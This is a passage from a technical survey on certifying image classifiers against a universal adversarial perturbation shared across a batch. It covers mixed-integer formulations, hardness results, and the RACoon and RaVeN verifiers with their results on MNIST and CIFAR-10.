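On average, a larger batch can't lower the certified share. If we split a batch into two parts and certify each separately, the attacker may use a different $\delta$ for each part, so the two certified counts add up to at most the count for the whole batch. Per-input verification is the extreme case, with one input in each part. On one MNIST network, Zeng and colleagues found higher certified shares when they used more images. Larger batches also tighten their statistical estimate of the accuracy on images outside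 the batch.

### Why counting is hard

With two classes, the attacker faces one linear inequality $g_i(\delta) \le 0$ per input and wants a $\delta$ in the ball that satisfies as many as possible. When no $\delta$ satisfies them all, this is known in optimisation as the maximum feasible subsystem problem. Amaldi, Bruglieri and Casale study the version in which every variable has fixed limits, as the coordinates of $\delta$ do, in *A Two-Phase Relaxation-Based Heuristic for the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem*. One of their applications is setting the power of television transmitters to cover as much territory as possible.

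The problem with several classes is almost the same. There is one inequality for each input and each wrong class, but the attacker gains nothing by satisfying two for the same input. This leads to a slimmer programme with the same result:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i,j} s_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_{ij}(\delta) \le \tau (1 - s_{ij}), \quad \sum_j s_{ij} \le 1, \quad s_{ij} \in \{0, 1\}, \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

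The programme's value is the largest number of inputs that the bounds fail to certify under one $\delta$. Here $s_{ij} = 1$ marks any wrong class whose bound is zero or negative, even if another wrong class has a lower bound. The programme therefore doesn't need the variables $q_i$ or the comparisons between classes.

The maximum feasible subsystem problem is NP-hard. Amaldi and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can come arbitrarily close to the optimum on every instance. A simple algorithm always finds a feasible subsystem with at least half as many inequalities as the largest one. That guarantee assumes unbounded variables, so it fails when the perturbation is confined to a ball.

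To see this, give each input a coordinate of its own, declare some pairs of inputs to be in conflict, and let the radius be 1. Define the bounds as

$$g_i(\delta) \ =\ -\delta_i + \sum_{k \text{ in conflict with } i} (1 + \delta_k) .$$

Every term in the sum is at least 0. If $i$ and $k$ are in conflict, then $g_i(\delta) \le 0$ requires $\delta_i \ge 1 + \delta_k$, and $g_k(\delta) \le 0$ requires $\delta_k \ge 1 + \delta_i$. These cannot both hold, so the two inputs never fail together. But the attacker can make any group without conflicts fail together by setting its coordinates to $1$ and all others to $-1$. The largest number of simultaneous failures is therefore the size of the largest group without conflicts. Finding this size is the maximum independent set problem, and unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum. So finding the largest number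 of failures is hard even with two classes and exact linear margins, whereas a single linear programme decides whether all the inputs can fail together.

These results concern the worst case, and a batch of 20 images is usually manageable, but the large constant $\tau$ can still cause trouble. Amaldi and colleagues warn that programmes of this type are often too hard for the best solvers even at medium size, and that a very large constant makes the linear programmes inside the solver numerically unstable. A large constant also weakens the lower bounds from these linear programmes. If $q_i$ may be a fraction, the constraint $w_i \le \tau q_i$ allows $w_i = 1$ with $q_i = 1/\tau$, which is almost zero when $\tau$ is large. Computing a separate constant for each constraint therefore helps. In the slimmer programme, the smallest safe constant is the largest value of $g_{ij}$ over the ball, $b_{ij}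 + \varepsilon \|a_{ij}\|_1$, or zero if that is negative.

Solvers also accept values that are only approximately integers. With a tolerance of $10^{-5}$ and $\tau = 10^5$, a solver may treat $q_i = 10^{-5}$ as 0 and so count an input as a failure even though its bound is as high as 1. This makes the certified accuracy too low, but the certificate is still valid.

### Adding certified subsets

Suppose we have already proved that the inputs in some subset $S$ share no adversarial perturbation. Whatever $\delta$ the attacker picks, the network then classifies at least one member of $S$ correctly. In the mixed-integer programme this becomes one linear constraint:

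$$\sum_{i \in S} q_i \ \ge\ 1 .$$

Suresh and colleagues' verifier, *RABBit*, adds such a constraint for every subset it certifies by splitting the problem into cases. If ties count as errors, the proof for $S$ must also rule out ties.

Take three inputs and suppose that the subsets $\{1, 2\}$ and $\{2, 3\}$ are certified. The constraints are $q_1 + q_2 \ge 1$ and $q_2 + q_3 \ge 1$. The smallest possible total is 1, with $q_2 = 1$ and $q_1 = q_3 = 0$, so at most two of the three inputs can fail. The two certificates cannot prove more than this. In the conflict construction above, let input 2 be in conflict with inputs 1 and 3:

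$$g_1 = 1 + \delta_2 - \delta_1, \qquad g_2 = 2 + \delta_1 + \delta_3 - \delta_2, \qquad g_3 = 1 + \delta_2 - \delta_3 .$$

The average of $g_1$ and $g_2$ is $\tfrac12(3 + \delta_3)$, which is at least 1, so it certifies $\{1, 2\}$. The average of $g_2$ and $g_3$ is $\tfrac12(3 + \delta_1)$, which certifies $\{2, 3\}$. But at $\delta = (1, -1, 1)$ the three bounds are $-1$, $5$ and $-1$, and inputs 1 and 3 both fail. If $\{1, 3\}$ were certified as well, at most one input could fail under any single perturbation.

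Certificates for small subsets give the strongest guarantees. Ten certified pairs with no input in common guarantee 10 correct answers out of 20, whereas a certificate for the full batch guarantees only one. If every pair is certified, at most one input can fail. Guaranteeing 60% accuracy on a batch of 20 using only subsets of nine would require certifying all 167,960 of them.

The older literature on inequalities has a counterpart to this idea, called an irreducible infeasible subsystem. It is a group of inequalities that cannot all hold, although they can if any one of them is left out. Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter (2002) point out in *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs* that making the remaining inequalities hold together requires deleting at least one from each such group. For the attacker, deleting an inequality means giving up on one input. A certified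 subset is a group of this kind if removing any input loses the certificate, provided there are two classes and the proof uses the same bounds. A system of inequalities may contain exponentially many such groups, so exact methods generate them only as needed.

When a certificate for $S$ uses the same bounds as the mixed-integer programme, the new constraint cannot change the optimal value, although it may help the solver reach it sooner. The constraint raises the value only if the proof for $S$ uses information that the bounds do not contain. For example, in the two-input network with score $p + \tfrac12 \mathrm{ReLU}(q)$, when the inputs are $0.2$ from the boundary, the radius is 1 and the slope is 0, the bounds alone certify neither input. The sum of the true margins proves that the pair has no common perturbation, so we can add the constraint $q_1 + q_2 \ge 1$, which raises the certified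 accuracy from 0 to 50%.

The constraint does not work with the programme of Theorem 1 as it stands, because the left-hand inequality there forces $q_i$ to 0 wherever the hardest bound is negative. If this happens for every member of $S$ at some $\delta$, the new constraint cannot hold, so the solver discards that $\delta$ instead of counting one more correct answer.

For instance, let $\delta$ range from $-1$ to $1$, let inputs 1 and 2 have the bound $0.5 - \delta$ and input 3 the bound $0.8 - \delta$, and suppose that a separate proof certifies $\{1, 2\}$. At $\delta = 0.9$ all three bounds are negative, and the network may classify only one input correctly. The flawed programme discards every $\delta$ above $0.5$, so it gives a minimum of two correctly classified inputs out of three. Without the left-hand inequality, $q_1$ or $q_2$ may be 1 even where the bounds are negative, and the programme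 gives the correct minimum of one. *RABBit* uses the same one-way rule, in which a positive bound forces the variable to 1 but a negative bound does not force it to 0.

### How much the shared perturbation gains on real networks

Zeng and colleagues compared their programme with per-input verification on 100 random images per dataset, and repeated each test three times with different random seeds. Both methods used bounds from auto_LiRPA. Conv-small and Conv-4-layer each have four layers and differ mainly in the width of one hidden layer, while Conv-big has seven layers. The table gives the average percentage of MNIST images that each method certified, with the per-input result before the arrow and the shared-perturbation result after it. The attacked training images contained perturbations of up to 32/255.

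| Training | Radius | Conv-small | Conv-4-layer | Conv-big |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4/255 | 94.00 → 95.00 | 93.33 → 95.33 | 41.67 → 45.33 |
| Ordinary | 6/255 | 80.67 → 86.33 | 69.00 → 78.67 | 6.67 → 8.67 |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 52.33 → 63.33 | 40.67 → 52.0 | 0 → 0 |
| On attacked images | 16/255 | 94.67 → 95.33 | 96.67 → 97.00 | 69.67 → 70.67 |
| On attacked images | 32/255 | 34.67 → 44.33 | 54.33 → 67.0 | 0 → 0 |

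The gain is largest at intermediate values, up to 12.67 percentage points for Conv-4-layer at radius 32/255. When per-input verification already certifies almost every image, there is little to gain. When the bounds are very loose, a single $\delta$ makes at least one bound negative for every image, and requiring a shared perturbation no longer helps. This happened with Conv-big at the larger radii. A certified accuracy of 0 does not mean the attacker can fool the network on all 100 images, and Zeng and colleagues suspect that looser bounds explain the largest network's low scores.

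For Conv-4-layer at 8/255, the standard deviation across the three runs was about 6 percentage points for each method, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The gain cannot be negative, though, because with the same bounds and images the programme can never certify fewer inputs than per-input verification.

The CIFAR-10 tests used only networks trained on attacked images, since ordinary training left the networks very vulnerable even at 1/255. For the smaller of two residual networks (networks with connections that skip layers), the certified share rose from 43.33% to 46.33% at radius 1/255 and from 28.67% to 33.00% at 3/255. For the larger one, it rose from 51.00% to 54.67% at 1/255, and both methods certified nothing at 3/255.

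The gain is smaller when per-input verification can tune its slopes. In eleven tests by Suresh and colleagues, using batches of 50 correctly classified images, the programme of Zeng and colleagues certified between 0 and 6.2 percentage points more than per-input verification with tuned slopes. Three of the tests showed no gain. The largest gain, from 9.8% to 16.0%, was on an MNIST network with ordinary training.

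Banerjee and Singh applied the same kind of count to strings of 20 handwritten binary digits, where one faulty input device might distort every image in the same way. They calculated a provable upper limit on how many digits a network could misread. Requiring the perturbation to be shared lowered this limit by one digit on four of six networks, for example from 19 to 18, and did not lower it on the other two.

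Zeng and colleagues also checked their certificates against three universal attacks on the MNIST networks trained on attacked images. DF-UAP lowers the score of the correct class relative to the highest-scoring wrong class. Cos-UAP changes the direction of the image's score vector, and Adv-UAP first builds an adversarial example for each image and then a universal perturbation. The accuracy under each attack was always higher than the certified accuracy; a lower value would have exposed an error in the certificates. The comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from loose bounds and how much from attacks that miss the worst perturbation.

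A backdoor provides a sharper test, because the tester already knows a perturbation that fools the network. When Conv-small was trained on MNIST data in which 20% of the images carried a faint trigger of size 5/255, its certified accuracy fell steeply before the radius reached 5/255. This drop came at a much smaller radius than for the same network trained on clean data.

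## Can the executions be analysed together so that the programme succeeds more often?

The linear programme already makes the best possible use of its bounds, so it can succeed more often only if the bounds improve. So far a verifier has computed them for each input separately. It chooses the slopes of one execution without regard to the others, and it relaxes each ReLU without using the fact that the same $\delta$ enters every execution. The verifier can improve the bounds by choosing the slopes of several executions together, or by bounding the difference between two executions at every layer.

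### A slope that suits both inputs

The small network with score $p + \tfrac12 \mathrm{ReLU}(q)$ shows why separate choices can be poor. For the inputs $0.2$ from the decision boundary and radius 1, the bounds are

$$g_1(\delta) = 0.2 + \delta_1 + \tfrac12 \alpha\,\delta_2, \qquad g_2(\delta) = -0.05 - \delta_1 - \tfrac14 \delta_2 .$$

The minimum of $g_1$ alone is $-0.8 - \tfrac12\alpha$. The best slope for $x_1$ alone is therefore $\alpha = 0$, which gives $-0.8$, the true lowest margin. A verifier that tunes each input separately chooses this slope, and the linear programme then returns $t^* = -0.05$ and fails.

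For the pair, the average of the two bounds matters:

$$\tfrac12 \bigl( g_1(\delta) + g_2(\delta) \bigr) \ =\ 0.075 + \bigl( \tfrac14\alpha - \tfrac18 \bigr)\,\delta_2 .$$

Its lowest value over the ball is $0.075 - \tfrac14\,|\alpha - \tfrac12|$. Equal weights are best for every $\alpha$ here, because any others leave a large coefficient on $\delta_1$, so this expression is also $t^*$. It rises from $-0.05$ at $\alpha = 0$ to $0.075$ at $\alpha = \tfrac12$, then falls to $-0.05$ at $\alpha = 1$. Any slope from $0.2$ to $0.8$ certifies the pair.

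The slope $\tfrac12$ makes the bound for $x_1$ alone worse, since its lowest value drops from $-0.8$ to $-1.05$. That value occurs at $\delta = (-1, -1)$, where $g_2$ is $1.2$, so it doesn't help an attacker who needs both bounds to be low. Such an attacker needs a positive $\delta_2$, where the new slope raises $g_1$, for example by $0.25$ at $(-0.25,\, 1)$, the minimiser for $\alpha = 0$.

With $\alpha = \tfrac12$ and radius $\varepsilon$, the programme gives $t^* = 0.2 - \tfrac18\varepsilon$. It rules out a common perturbation up to radius $1.6$, compared with $0.8$ for $\alpha = 0$ and $0.2$ for per-input verification. The true minimum is $0.2$ at every radius. The remaining error of $\tfrac18\varepsilon$ comes from the upper line in $g_2$, which has no free slope.

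Fast-Lin's rule, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, would have given the slope $\tfrac12$ without any search. The rule works here because the unit has the same range in both executions, so the coefficients of $\delta_2$ cancel. With two real images, a unit usually has a different range in each execution, and the slopes of a network's thousands of units interact, so the best slopes have to be found numerically.

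### Gradient steps on slopes and multipliers

Banerjee and Singh built a verifier called RACoon that does this. It maximises the function $G$, which served earlier as a certificate for fixed bounds, over the slopes as well as the multipliers:

$$G(\alpha, \lambda) \ =\ \sum_i \lambda_i\, b_i(\alpha_i) \ -\ \varepsilon\, \Bigl\| \sum_i \lambda_i\, a_i(\alpha_i) \Bigr\|_1 .$$

$\alpha_i$ stands for the slopes of all undecided ReLUs in execution $i$. Four inputs with 3,000 undecided ReLUs each give 12,000 slopes but only four multipliers. The formula has no inner minimisation over $\delta$, so ordinary deep-learning software can compute its gradient with respect to every slope and multiplier at once. For a Euclidean ball, the only change is that the penalty uses the Euclidean length of the averaged coefficients.

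In the small example, if the search starts at $\alpha = 0$ with equal multipliers, the derivative of $G$ with respect to $\alpha$ is $\tfrac14$, so a gradient step raises the slope. With all the weight on $x_1$, as in separate tuning, the derivative is $-\tfrac12$, so a step would lower the slope. One joint step with step size 1 leads to $\alpha = \tfrac14$, where $G = 0.0125$. This positive value already proves that the pair has no common perturbation, although the maximum of $G$ is six times as high.

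RACoon can stop at any step without risking a false certificate, because $G$ is a valid lower bound for all permitted slopes and multipliers. In general, $G$ is not concave in the slopes and multipliers together, so the search may get stuck in a local maximum and miss a certificate that better values would give.

The argument requires every slope and multiplier to stay in its permitted range, so after each step RACoon moves any value that has left its range back into it. If a slope were above 1, for example, the lower line would lie above the ReLU for positive $z$, and the resulting bound could exceed the true margin.

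Banerjee and Singh's Theorem 4.2 compares the best result of joint tuning with the best result of separate tuning. Let $t^*(G)$ be the largest value of $G$ over all permitted slopes and multipliers, and let $t^*(\overline G)$ be the best per-input bound when each input has its own optimal slopes. Then

$$t^*(\overline G) \ \le\ t^*(G) .$$

The proof uses the separately tuned slopes and puts all the weight on the best input, which makes $G$ equal to $t^*(\overline G)$. With separately tuned slopes, the linear programme's value lies between the two values, because the programme optimises the multipliers but not the slopes. In the small example, the three values in increasing order are $-0.8$, $-0.05$ and $0.075$. For the pair of MNIST images tested earlier at radius 0.12, the first two were about $-0.2$ and $-0.05$, and the third was above zero.

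The theorem applies to exact maxima, which a gradient search may not reach. A verifier can still be sure of doing at least as well as separate tuning if it starts from the separately tuned slopes, with all the weight on the best input, and keeps the highest value of $G$ it finds.

### Choosing groups from a batch

A batch of 20 inputs has 1,048,575 non-empty subsets, and each would need its own search, so RACoon searches only a few. It first sets aside every input that an ordinary verifier proves safe. It then ranks the others by their per-input bounds, keeps the $k_0$ inputs that came closest to being proved safe, and tunes the slopes jointly for every subset of these with at most $k_1$ members.

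Banerjee and Singh use $k_0 = 6$ and $k_1 = 4$, which gives $6 + 15 + 20 + 15 = 56$ subsets. For each subset, RACoon takes 20 steps of Adam, a standard gradient method. Each step takes about as much computation as bounding every member of the subset once. The 56 subsets have 156 members in total, so the search takes roughly as much computation as bounding a single input 3,120 times.

The ranking places inputs that need only a small improvement first, but it does not account for how strongly the attacks on different inputs conflict. Two inputs with the bounds $a \cdot \delta$ and $-a \cdot \delta$ have $t^* = 0$ however large $a$ is, so they share no adversarial perturbation. But a large $a$ gives both of them very low per-input bounds, which puts them at the bottom of the ranking, so RACoon may never try them together.

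With ten classes, each image has nine wrong ones, so a group of four images has $9^4 = 6{,}561$ combinations of wrong classes. A separate search for each combination would take too long. RACoon searches for slopes using only one combination, which takes the wrong class with the lowest initial bound for each image. It then uses those slopes to bound the margins over each image's other eight wrong classes. These bounds are valid because any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, but they may be loose because the search did not include those classes.

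Each of the six selected inputs belongs to 26 of the 56 subsets, so it receives up to 26 new bounds for each wrong class. RACoon puts all of them into the mixed-integer programme together with the original bounds. A real variable $o_{ij}$ stands for the margin of input $i$ over class $j$ and must be at least as large as every available bound:

$$a_{ij}^{(\ell)} \cdot \delta + b_{ij}^{(\ell)} \ \le\ o_{ij} \qquad \text{for every } \ell .$$

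These constraints are linear and add no yes-or-no variables. They include the bounds that Zeng and colleagues would use, so the certified accuracy cannot be lower than with their method.

Keeping several bounds can help even if none is good by itself. In the small example, the slopes 0 and 1 each give $t^* = -0.05$. If the programme contains both versions of $g_1$, it returns $0.075$, the same value that slope $\tfrac12$ gives. The average of the two versions is the bound with slope $\tfrac12$, so the solver obtains this value by giving weight $\tfrac14$ to each version and $\tfrac12$ to $g_2$.

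### How much joint tuning adds

Banerjee and Singh tested RACoon on 14 combinations of network and radius. For each combination, they drew ten random batches (20 images per batch for MNIST, 10 for CIFAR-10) and averaged the worst-case accuracy they could prove. They also ran a version that tunes the slopes for each image separately and then solves the mixed-integer programme with a shared $\delta$. Comparing this version with RACoon isolates the effect of joint tuning. The table gives the results for seven of the combinations as percentages.

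| Dataset and network | Training | Radius | Shared $\delta$, fixed slopes | Shared $\delta$, slopes tuned per image | RACoon | RACoon's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvSmall | Ordinary | 0.08 | 48.0 | 50.5 | 54.0 | 5.2 s |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | COLT | 0.15 | 69.0 | 72.5 | 85.5 | 2.7 s |
| MNIST, IBPMedium | IBP | 0.20 | 82.0 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 2.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | Ordinary | 1/255 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 58.0 | 7.2 s |
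| CIFAR-10, IBPSmall | IBP | 6/255 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 39.0 | 6.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, IBPMedium | IBP | 3/255 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 71.0 | 6.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | DiffAI | 3/255 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 11.9 s |

All of these are convolutional networks with four to seven layers. COLT, IBP and DiffAI are training methods that aim at provable robustness.

The largest improvement over the method of Zeng and colleagues was on IBPSmall, from 17% to 39%. Tuning the slopes image by image accounts for 12 of those 22 percentage points, and joint tuning for the other 10. On the network trained with COLT, joint tuning accounts for most of the improvement, 13 of 16.5 points. Over all 14 combinations, joint tuning added between 0 and 13 points, with a median of 3.5.

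Some of the gains are small. For the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the increase from 55% to 58% is three more images out of the 100 in the ten batches. A gain this small would probably change in size with other images.

Joint tuning also lowered the proven limit on how many digits are misread in a string of 20 binary digits. For the IBPMedium network at radius 0.30, the method of Zeng and colleagues could prove only that at most 11 digits would be wrong on average. RACoon lowered this limit to 3 in under two seconds.

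RACoon took between 2 and 12 seconds per batch in the main tests, usually two to four times as long as the method of Zeng and colleagues. With larger batches it was sometimes faster. For 50 MNIST images and the ordinarily trained ConvSmall, RACoon took 4.2 seconds and the other method took 31.8, because RACoon removes the images already proved safe before calling the mixed-integer solver. In these tests, the gradient steps ran on a fast graphics processor (an NVIDIA A100).

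Most of the benefit of analysing executions together comes from pairs. On four MNIST networks, Banerjee and Singh found that allowing groups of four instead of only pairs never added more than one percentage point to the certified accuracy. Increasing $k_0$, the number of inputs considered, helped much more. On IBPSmall at radius 0.15, raising $k_0$ from 2 to 7 while using only pairs and single inputs increased the certified accuracy from 55.5% to 69.5%.

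### Bounding the difference between two executions

Joint tuning still relaxes each ReLU in each execution separately. In the small example, this lets the unit output a low value in the execution for $x_1$ and a high value in the execution for $x_2$. In the real network, the unit receives $\delta_2$ in both executions because the second coordinate of both inputs is 0, so it must give the same output in both.

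*Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Xu and Singh, 2024) uses such relationships in a verifier called RaVeN. For every pair of executions, RaVeN's DiffPoly component computes bounds on the difference between each unit's values in the two executions.

DiffPoly starts at the input layer, where the shared perturbation cancels:

$$(x_a + \delta) - (x_b + \delta) \ =\ x_a - x_b .$$

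The difference between the two perturbed inputs is therefore known exactly, although the inputs themselves are not. A linear layer multiplies this difference by its weights, and its constant terms cancel. So for every unit in the first hidden layer, the difference between the values entering it in the two executions is also known exactly.

Now consider a ReLU that receives $z_a$ in one execution and $z_b$ in the other, and write

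$$d = z_a - z_b, \qquad w = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_b) .$$

The ReLU never decreases when its input rises, and it never rises by more than its input does. So $w$ always lies between 0 and $d$. If $d$ cannot be negative, DiffPoly uses $0 \le w \le d$. If $d$ cannot be positive, it uses $d \le w \le 0$. In deeper layers, $d$ may be known only to lie in a range $[L, U]$ with $L < 0 < U$, and DiffPoly then encloses $w$ between two lines:

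$$\frac{L\,(U - d)}{U - L} \ \le\ w \ \le\ \frac{U\,(d - L)}{U - L} .$$

The upper line runs from 0 at $d = L$ to $U$ at $d = U$, like the upper line for a single ReLU. The lower line runs from $L$ to 0 over the same interval.

DiffPoly can also use the fact that the unit is always on or always off in an execution. If it is on in both, $w = d$, and if it is off in both, $w = 0$. DiffPoly can also subtract the ordinary bounds for the two executions from each other. It keeps whichever bound gives the tighter numerical range, then repeats this for the next layer, substituting backwards to the input as CROWN and DeepPoly do. Smooth units such as the sigmoid work similarly, except that $w$ lies between $d$ times the unit's smallest slope and $d$ times its largest slope over the relevant range.

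In the small example $d = 0$, so $w = 0$. The ReLU outputs cancel when we add the two margins, and the sum is exactly $0.4$. The larger margin is therefore at least $0.2$, which is the true minimum. Joint tuning could reach only $0.075$.

The result changes gradually when the inputs no longer agree in the second coordinate. Suppose we move $x_2$ to $(-0.2,\, 0.1)$. The unit now receives $\delta_2$ in one execution and $\delta_2 + 0.1$ in the other, so $d = -0.1$ and $-0.1 \le w \le 0$. The margins add up to $0.4 + \tfrac12 w$, which is at least $0.35$, so the larger margin is at least $0.175$. This is again the true minimum. When the two numbers that enter a unit are further apart, the interval between $0$ and $d$ is wider and the constraint excludes less.

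### A pair that joint tuning cannot certify

Banerjee, Xu and Singh illustrate RaVeN with a network that has two inputs $p$ and $q$, two hidden units and two classes. The score of the first class is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(p - q) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-2p + q),$$

and the score of the second class is minus this number. The input $(14, 11)$ belongs to the first class and $(11, 14)$ to the second, and the radius is 6.

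If we write $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the outputs of the first hidden unit in the two executions, and $v'_1$ and $v'_2$ for those of the second hidden unit, the margins are

$$m_1 = 2\,(v_1 - v'_1), \qquad m_2 = 2\,(v'_2 - v_2) .$$

The best per-input bound is $-13.25$, while the programme with a shared $\delta$ and fixed slopes gives $-5.306$. Both calculations use DeepZ, a fast verifier that also encloses each ReLU between two parallel lines.

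RaVeN's programme includes the hidden units of both executions as variables and keeps both lower lines, $0$ and $z$, for every undecided ReLU. It gives $-1.564$ without any difference constraints.

Joint tuning cannot do better than this. Several executions that share $\delta$ form one larger network whose only input is $\delta$. For given ranges, the best slopes for such a network give the same bound as a linear programme with both lower lines. Here the ranges of the hidden units are already exact. The maximum of $G$ is also $-1.564$, with multipliers of about $0.98$ and $0.02$, so no choice of slopes and multipliers can certify this pair.

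The difference constraints can. The inputs differ by $(3, -3)$, whatever $\delta$ is. The number that enters the first hidden unit is therefore always 6 higher in the first execution than in the second, and the number that enters the second hidden unit is always 9 lower. DiffPoly concludes that

$$0 \ \le\ v_1 - v_2 \ \le\ 6, \qquad -9 \ \le\ v'_1 - v'_2 \ \le\ 0 .$$

Subtracting the separate bounds for the first unit would have allowed a difference of up to $20.625$ instead of 6. The sum of the margins is now easy to bound:

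$$m_1 + m_2 \ =\ 2\,(v_1 - v_2) - 2\,(v'_1 - v'_2) \ \ge\ 0 .$$

The two margins can never both be negative, and RaVeN's programme returns 0. This is also the exact answer, because for $\delta = (0, 5)$ the inputs become $(14, 16)$ and $(11, 19)$, both hidden units are off in both executions, and all the scores are zero.

The certificate therefore holds only if a tie counts as correct. The network gives both classes a score of zero on the unperturbed input $(11, 14)$. If ties counted as errors, $\delta = (0, 5)$ would be a common perturbation.

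### RaVeN on real images

RaVeN finishes with a mixed-integer programme that counts the correctly classified inputs, as in the method of Zeng and colleagues. Banerjee and colleagues tested RaVeN on batches of five images and averaged the results over 20 random batches. The gains were large on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 trained with IBP. At radius 8/255, RaVeN proved a worst-case accuracy of 37%, while per-input verification and the method of Zeng and colleagues proved almost nothing. The method of Zeng and colleagues never gained more than one percentage point over per-input verification on this network at any radius tested. On the corresponding MNIST network at radius 0.15, RaVeN proved a worst-case accuracy 53 percentage points higher than either of the other methods.

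On the CIFAR-10 network at radius 8/255, removing the difference constraints from the programme but keeping all the hidden layers reduced the proportion proved from 37% to 15%.

RaVeN also did better there than two per-input verifiers that can prove or disprove any claim about a single input, given enough time. With up to two minutes per image, MNBaB proved 25% and α,β-CROWN 16%. More time might have raised these figures, but only up to the share of images that individually withstand every perturbation. RaVeN took about 8 seconds per batch, compared with 23 for MNBaB and 40 for α,β-CROWN.

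One experiment used a small fully connected network to read strings of 20 binary digits. At radius 0.25, RaVeN proved that at most 10 digits would be misread on average, compared with 18 for MNBaB and 18.5 for α,β-CROWN. On a version of the network with sigmoid units, α,β-CROWN gave better limits than RaVeN at small radii, so tracking differences between executions does not always make up for weaker bounds on each one.

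The batches and radii differ from those in RACoon's main tests, so these scores cannot be used to tell which of the two verifiers is stronger on the same task. RACoon's search can also tighten the ranges of units in deeper layers, whereas RaVeN takes these ranges from an ordinary verifier and leaves them unchanged.

DiffPoly can also check properties unrelated to common perturbations, such as monotonicity, which means that raising a certain input feature never lowers the output. On a network for census data, RaVeN verified monotonicity for 66% of the relevant features at the largest radius, while Pasado, a specialised verifier, verified it for 2%. At small radii, Pasado verified slightly more than RaVeN, 94% against 92%.

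### The cost of comparing every pair

RaVeN compares every pair of executions, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the batch size. Five images form 10 pairs, 20 images form 190 and 50 images form 1,225. DiffPoly's worst-case running time grows as $k^2 n^3$ for $k$ executions of a network with $n$ units. The pairs are independent, so a program could process them in parallel, but the published implementation handles them one at a time.

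The final programme grows too, and solving it often takes longer than computing the bounds. RACoon's programme contains only $\delta$, the margins and the variables for counting, so adding hidden units does not enlarge it. RaVeN's programme has a variable for every unit in every execution, and up to about $k^2 n$ constraints. RaVeN uses yes-or-no variables only for the outputs, so it needs just 11 per image for ten classes.

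On the MNIST networks, RaVeN took between 2 and 23 seconds for five images. On the two larger CIFAR-10 networks, which have more than two million parameters each, it took 185 and 200 seconds, of which the mixed-integer solver used about 162 seconds each time. Zeng and colleagues' method took 16 and 37 seconds on the same networks. The strings of 20 digits required 190 pairs but took only a few seconds, because that network has 39,000 parameters.

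## What is gained by splitting the problem into cases?

In the small network with score $p + \tfrac12 \mathrm{ReLU}(q)$, the best slope raises $t^*$ to $0.075$ for the inputs that lie $0.2$ from the boundary, but the true minimum is $0.2$. The remaining gap comes from relaxing the ReLU separately in each execution.

At $\delta_2 = 0$, for example, the lines that enclose the ReLU allow any output from 0 to $\tfrac12$, although the unit outputs 0. Every permitted lower line passes through the origin, so no choice of $\alpha$ narrows this range.

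### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, studied every method that encloses each nonlinear layer in its own convex set. For a ReLU, the smallest such set is the triangle between the upper line and the two lower lines, $0$ and $z$. Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly each use only part of this triangle, so none can prove more than a linear programme that uses the whole triangle for every unit. Salman and colleagues also proved that switching to the dual problem does not help, even if one starts from the unrelaxed network.

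Salman and colleagues then measured how much this limit matters, using over 22 CPU-years to solve the linear programmes for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The radii they proved this way were only slightly larger than those from a method that needs less computation. The smallest adversarial perturbations that projected gradient descent found were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the radii from the linear programmes. Weak attacks could explain part of that gap, but they also proved far fewer images robust with the relaxation than with an exact mixed-integer solver.

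Joint tuning has the same limit, which RaVeN overcomes with constraints that link a unit's values in two executions. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, overcome it within a single execution. The triangle treats a ReLU's input $z$ as one variable, although $z$ is a weighted sum of many earlier units' outputs, each with its own range. They describe the tightest convex set for the ReLU and this sum together. This set can require exponentially many inequalities, but their algorithm finds a violated one in linear time, so a verifier can add inequalities as needed. Their fast version proved more than the best possible triangle-based method. Their approach would not help in the small network, because its ReLU has only one incoming variable and the tightest set is then the triangle itself.

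### One ReLU, two cases

Another way to remove the error is to split the problem at the bend of the ReLU. If $z \ge 0$ the unit outputs $z$, and if $z \le 0$ it outputs 0. The unit is linear in each case, so it needs no relaxation.

In the small network, the case $\delta_2 \ge 0$ gives the exact margins

$$m_1 = 0.2 + \delta_1 + \tfrac12 \delta_2, \qquad m_2 = 0.2 - \delta_1 - \tfrac12 \delta_2,$$

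and the case $\delta_2 \le 0$ gives

$$m_1 = 0.2 + \delta_1, \qquad m_2 = 0.2 - \delta_1 .$$

The margins add up to $0.4$ in both cases, so each case has $t^* = 0.2$. Every $\delta$ in the ball belongs to at least one case, so the lower of the two values is valid for the whole ball. The lower value equals the true minimum at every radius.

Branch and bound repeats this step. The verifier computes a bound for each case, sets aside the cases whose bound is non-negative, and splits the others on another ReLU. Fixing one unit also narrows the ranges of units in later layers, which tightens their relaxations. Once the verifier has split every undecided ReLU, the network is linear in each case and the bounds can be exact. But $N$ undecided units can produce $2^N$ cases, so on a real network a verifier can split only a small fraction of the units.

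With several executions, the same unit may need a separate split in each. Suppose we move $x_2$ to $(-0.2,\, 0.1)$. The unit then receives $\delta_2$ in the first execution and $\delta_2 + 0.1$ in the second, which gives four combinations:

| Unit in the execution for $x_1$ | Unit in the execution for $x_2$ | Range of $\delta_2$ | $t^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $0$ to $1$ | $0.175$ |
| off | on | $-0.1$ to $0$ | $0.175$ |
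| off | off | $-1$ to $-0.1$ | $0.2$ |
| on | off | none | – |

The lowest value, $0.175$, is again exact. The last combination cannot occur because both executions receive the same $\delta$. The network from the RaVeN example, which joint tuning could not certify at any slope, has two hidden units that are undecided in both executions. At most nine of the 16 combinations can occur because, with a shared $\delta$, the same execution always gives a particular unit the larger input. Splitting into all of these cases gives the exact value 0.

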